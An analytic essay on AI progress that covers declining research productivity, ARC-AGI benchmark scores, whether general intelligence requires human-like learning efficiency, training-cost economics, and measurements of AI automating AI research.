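Computer chips are the best-known example of falling research productivity in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. By 2014 this number was 18 times as high as in 1971. Since the growth rate hadn't changed, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Estimates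 of the fall range from a factor of 8 to a factor of 352, depending on which spending counts as chip research.

They found declines almost everywhere else they looked. Research productivity in breeding better corn seed fell by a factor of 52 between 1969 and 2009, and in the American economy as a whole it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

The meaning of these figures depends on what counts as one unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that a doubling now is a far bigger step than a doubling in 1971. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the original, so the next doubling adds 32 million times the original density. Researchers' productivity would have risen sharply if it were measured by transistors added instead of percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential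 growth getting harder to achieve?"

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, using 45 years of data on American firms. Patents per unit of research have risen, while firms' average growth has fallen after allowing for growth in their patents. This suggests that firms produce as many ideas as ever and that something else is holding back growth. But a patent can cover a breakthrough or a minor adjustment, so more patents don't necessarily mean more progress.

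If research has become less productive, the consequences for AI depend on the cause. Part of the cause may lie in researchers themselves. The burden of knowledge lengthens their training, and Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that their average ability fell substantially as the profession expanded, and that this explains a large part of the decline in productivity. (Bloom and colleagues' measure already allows for some of this effect, because less able researchers tend to earn less and so count for less.) Neither cause would apply to AI in the same way, because copies of a trained model need no further schooling and are all equally able.

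The rest of the cause may be that the problems themselves have become harder. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* describes the view that people make the easy discoveries, such as the wheel, first and can make each only once, but it suggests that people may equally have become worse at finding new ideas. If the remaining problems are harder, AI will face the same difficulty, perhaps sooner because it works faster.

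Nobody has worked out how much of the decline comes from each cause, but TasteVal provides a small clue. The models' efficiency at matching the experts' scores has recently doubled every three months. Their final scores, measured as improvement over a simple starting solution, have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023. Models have been learning to match the experts faster than to surpass them. Models don't spend decades at school or become less able as their numbers grow, so at least some of the difficulty probably comes from the problems themselves.

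## Whether general intelligence requires learning as efficiently as people do

AI models now prove famous conjectures, but in training they learn far less from each example than people do. Whether such models could be generally intelligent depends partly on how general intelligence is defined, and partly on how capable an inefficient learner can become with enough data and money.

### Definitions with and without efficient learning

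ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The idea comes from François Chollet, the researcher who devised the tests. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at almost any one task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form:

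intelligence = average over many tasks of (value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those the system practised on. Priors are what the system knew about the task beforehand, and experience is what it took in while practising. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2,000. The first gets the higher score, unless she already knew a very similar game. The formula doesn't include computation, so thinking for an hour about every hand wouldn't lower a player's score.

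Other definitions are based only on performance. OpenAI describes AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems", and its charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A learner can meet one kind of definition without meeting the other. A bright six-year-old learns efficiently but couldn't do most paid jobs, whereas a machine that had mastered every existing job from a million examples of each would meet OpenAI's standard and fail ARC Prize's. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on the latest ARC-AGI test, the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the result didn't settle whether the model met OpenAI's standard.

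In practice the difference is smaller than it looks, because jobs change. An accountant who couldn't learn a new tax rule would soon stop being competent, so a test of performance that ran for several years would also test learning. But passing it would require only enough learning to keep up with the job, which may be less than a person can do.

### What the ARC-AGI tests show

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, which appeared in March 2026, consists of games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). According to the ARC Prize Foundation's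 technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge and assume only "core knowledge", such as the expectation that an object moves as a whole.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than its baseline.

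The best score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in early July, about 30% later that month and 99.9% in September. However, scores depend heavily on what a model can retain between moves. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other setup, the developer's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table combines scores from ARC Prize with figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

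| Model | Notes only | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The same thing happened with earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved once it could keep its reasoning. Two Claude models scored 99% on the public games when Zeng and colleagues had them write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone. But people don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the second column seems the fairer comparison with them.

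With preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines. The baseline is a median that leaves out anyone who didn't complete a level, so a typical member of the public would score well below 100%. The claim that humans can solve every game means only that some people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game in which only two of 12 players finished all six levels.

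Smaller systems have improved as well. In the ARC Prize competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the best score on the second version of the test was 24% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and this year's winner scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model and scored 75.56% on the games in nine hours on a single chip. It tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. The test games didn't change its weights, so everything it learned about them was in its context or files.

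ARC Prize doesn't regard these results as proof of AGI. The games always respond to an action the same way and have fixed goals, whereas most real situations are messier. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

Counting actions also leaves out most of what Chollet's formula divides by. GPT-6 Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw its first game, and that learning counts as part of its priors. People also have priors, from evolution and childhood, but nobody knows how to measure a model's priors and a person's on the same scale. The results therefore show that a model with rich priors can learn an unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person needs, but not that it could have acquired those priors from a childhood's worth of data.

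Some critics object that the puzzles favour human visual habits. A person sees the grid as a picture and notices a vertical line at once. If a model receives the grid as a list of numbers, row by row, the line is one number that recurs every 64 places. A low score might then reflect difficulty perceiving the grid more than poor reasoning. By contrast, the engineer Mithil Vakde argues that the first version of the test requires very few priors, because every concept in the test set also appears in the practice set. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that a small network he trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles solved 44% of the public test set. The network had some help, because its design included each cell's position in the grid.

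The objection is less useful for defending machines now that they beat the baseline, but it still matters for interpreting the human scores. People did much worse in Dubey and colleagues' video game once familiar visual cues were removed, so some of the efficiency measured in the baseline comes from human vision rather than learning.

### When inefficient learning is affordable

A developer can tolerate a model that needs vast amounts of data if enough people use the result. The cost of each use is:

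cost per use = F ÷ n + c

F is the cost of training the model, n is the number of times it is used, and c is the cost of running it once. If a company spends $10 billion on training and the model handles 100 billion sessions, training adds only 10 cents to the cost of each session.

People can't spread the cost of their training over as many uses. Suppose a doctor's education costs $500,000 and she sees 100,000 patients in her career. Her education adds $5 to the cost of seeing each patient. The model cost 20,000 times as much to train, but that adds only 10 cents to the cost of each use.

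Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that someone who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never find work, because they would spend their life studying and could then do only one job at a time. A model can do all that reading once and then work for millions of customers. Patel takes the fast-growing revenue of AI companies as evidence that training models this way is already worth the money for common office tasks.

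Teaching a model a skill costs more per use when the skill is rarely needed. Suppose experts charge $1 million for the examples a model needs to learn a skill. If customers use the skill ten million times, that adds 10 cents per use. If only 500 people ever need it, perhaps because it concerns a rare type of machine, that adds $2,000 per person.

Knowledge that goes out of date has a similar problem, because the cost of training is spread over only the uses it gets before then. If a model learns a skill from $1 million of examples and people use it 1,000 times a day for years, the training cost per use is low. If the rules change every ten days and the model has to learn them again from another $1 million of examples, training alone costs $100 per use.

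Much work also depends on local knowledge, such as which supplier delivers late or which manager wants to see the figures first. A new employee picks this up within weeks. No developer would pay hundreds of experts to teach it to a model, and often no such experts exist. Other data exist, but developers cannot get them. Few therapists can share recordings of their sessions, and companies rarely publish records of their negotiations.

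In-context learning avoids part of this problem. An office can give a model the office manual at the start of each session, which adds nothing to F but increases c, because the model has to read the manual every time. This works well for facts that fit on a few hundred pages, but less well for judgement that takes years to develop, for the same reasons that long contexts may not be a good substitute for memory.

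The share of work that falls into these categories varies by job. Patel thinks even software engineers regularly face problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that overall demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is today. So a machine could be very profitable and outperform people at a large share of paid work without ever learning as efficiently as they do. It is much less certain that such a machine could do nearly all paid work.

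### Different conclusions from the same gap

People who agree that machines need far more data than humans disagree about what that implies. Patel concludes that data, more than better algorithms, has driven recent progress. His best new argument starts from an Epoch AI estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can train on a leading model's answers, but it can't see the tricks that went into training that model. If those tricks were responsible for most of the progress, he reasons, catching up would take longer.

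That doesn't quite follow, because a model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its training techniques. A rival can copy the benefit of a better algorithm from those answers without knowing the algorithm itself. Patel's stronger evidence is the hundreds of experts that companies hire for each skill. Forethought also thinks it plausible that much of what researchers measure as better algorithms is better data.

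A more pessimistic view is that general intelligence is far off because it requires fast learning and nobody knows how to build a fast learner. One writer who holds this view put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. The writer's argument relies partly on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II. It began by imitating human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,000 to 60,000 years, by different estimates. It reached the top league, but its results there eventually levelled off. Some leading players suspected that this was because the league has only about 200 members per region, so its members met the program repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while it learned nothing about them. The writer argues that most jobs involve similar changes, so no amount of training in advance is enough.

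The case also included a claim from late 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Mathematical results from 2026 have refuted that. High scores on unfamiliar games weaken the claim that models can't adapt to new situations, at least over a few hours. The point about AlphaStar is harder to dismiss, because released models still don't update their weights from experience. But a forecast of less than one in a thousand requires near certainty that nobody will find a solution within several years, and new methods can spread quickly. During 2025, for example, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became central to training every leading model.

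Byrnes agrees that current algorithms lack something fundamental but draws a more alarming conclusion. The brain shows that a much better algorithm exists, so someone may discover it, and it might need very little hardware. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train and run a human-level AI. His best argument is that brains differ from language models in too many ways for size alone to explain the gap. Brains keep learning, they plan with a model of the world, and their cortical circuits look nothing like a language model's layers. The driving case supports the same conclusion.

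Byrnes's estimate of the hardware is much more speculative than his claim that something is missing. A gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 64 billion parameters at half a byte each, and the brain has over a thousand times as many synapses. If Landauer was right that a person's memory holds only about 125 megabytes, the chip might still have enough space. It could still be too slow, and critics have suggested that an AI on such a chip would take years or decades to reach an adult level. Byrnes bases his figure mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, which nobody has established.

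Others think the gap in learning efficiency comes mostly from factors researchers already understand. People start with better priors, practise in their imagination, and have enormous brains. Animals couldn't get more years of data, so natural selection would have favoured larger brains, whereas AI companies had plenty of text and chose smaller models. On this view, developers will close the gap by combining known methods. Most of these methods save data by using more computation, so AGI would need larger data centres rather than a gaming chip.

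This view has the advantage of relying on methods that already exist and work separately. But even the largest savings researchers have measured or extrapolated so far are far too small. Nobody has combined all the methods in a leading model, so together they might save more. One commenter compared the situation to 20 years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when many of its ingredients existed but nobody knew how to combine them.

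The ARC-AGI results fit this last view best, because within a few months models of a familiar kind became efficient at learning short games, without a new theory of learning. But the evidence about lasting knowledge stored in the weights still favors Patel and Byrnes. The pessimist and Byrnes nearly agree on what the problem is, but they disagree about how soon someone will solve it.

### Whether inefficient learners could discover efficient learning

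AI companies hope to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of inefficient learning. This could work even if those researchers learn inefficiently themselves, because inventing a learning algorithm is a different skill from learning quickly. They need to be good at research, and companies can supply an unusual amount of data on that.

Forethought examined whether a shortage of data would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. It argues that such systems wouldn't need millions of examples of every job, because they could first invent a learning algorithm that needs only a few. They could do this inside a data centre, since learning algorithms carry over to new subjects far better than trained networks do. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both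 chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The human brain, which evolved in hunter-gatherers, can likewise learn string theory.

The new algorithm would still need some examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share these records, because the resulting AI could help their competitors. A company could instead pay for a version that only it may use, but F would then be spread over only that company's uses.

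Two obstacles would slow the research itself. The first is the quality of training data, which developers now improve largely by collecting what skilled people already know. Once a model is better than those people, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then learning from its own answer.

The second obstacle is what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, there would be at most a few papers to learn from, all written by the system itself. A person might learn the technique from those papers, but an inefficient learner couldn't. The AI could match human researchers on the old methods and then fall behind them on its own inventions. To avoid this, it would have to write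 a large and varied set of examples for its successors, which takes time and computation.

Forethought expects these obstacles to slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose one stage of progress would take four months and the next only one month. If the obstacles make every stage 50% longer, the two stages take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much faster. This holds if the delay is about the same proportion each time, but it might not be. The first new technique would probably resemble the transformer, so much of what people have written would still help, while the fifth might have little in common with it. Forethought replies that the delay disappears once the AI learns efficiently, so it matters how early that happens.

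A commenter on the article raised a more basic objection. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and as a field advances, they have to keep updating that judgement from a small number of recent results, which requires efficient learning. If that is right, progress might not be able to accelerate until AI systems already learn about as efficiently as people, so acceleration couldn't be how they reach that level.

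In a partial reply, Forethought's article suggests that AI systems could make up for weak judgement by working in large numbers, checking constantly and thinking a great deal, while people could keep doing the parts of research that have little data. The search for an efficient learning algorithm is also easier to score than most research, because a researcher can train two algorithms on the same 10 million words and compare them within hours. Qiushi Engine has made a modest start with its BabyLM entries. But a score shows which of two ideas worked better on a small test, and researchers still have to judge which ideas are worth testing at full scale.

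### Measurements of AI doing AI research

Recent measurements show that AI models are improving rapidly at the parts of research that are easy to check. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time. Length is measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

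METR also gave models work that requires judgement. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are roughly what the commenter's objection predicts, and they agree with those of TasteVal and TASTE.

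OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without help, compared with 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers. The second rate may be low because such code depends on internal systems that no public text describes, in which case writing it would require local knowledge that is hard to acquire. The overall figures are hard to interpret because staff choose which tasks to hand over. They may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, or hand over harder ones as the agents improve.

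None of these figures directly measures whether research as a whole is speeding up. METR tried to find out at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

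Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warns that progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

If METR is right, AI can speed up AI research well before it learns as efficiently as people. That doesn't refute the commenter, who asked whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips. Anthropic has been adding chips, and its researchers still provide much of the judgement. To test the commenter's question, AI systems would have to choose the research directions themselves on a fixed amount of hardware, and nobody has yet reported a period when they did.
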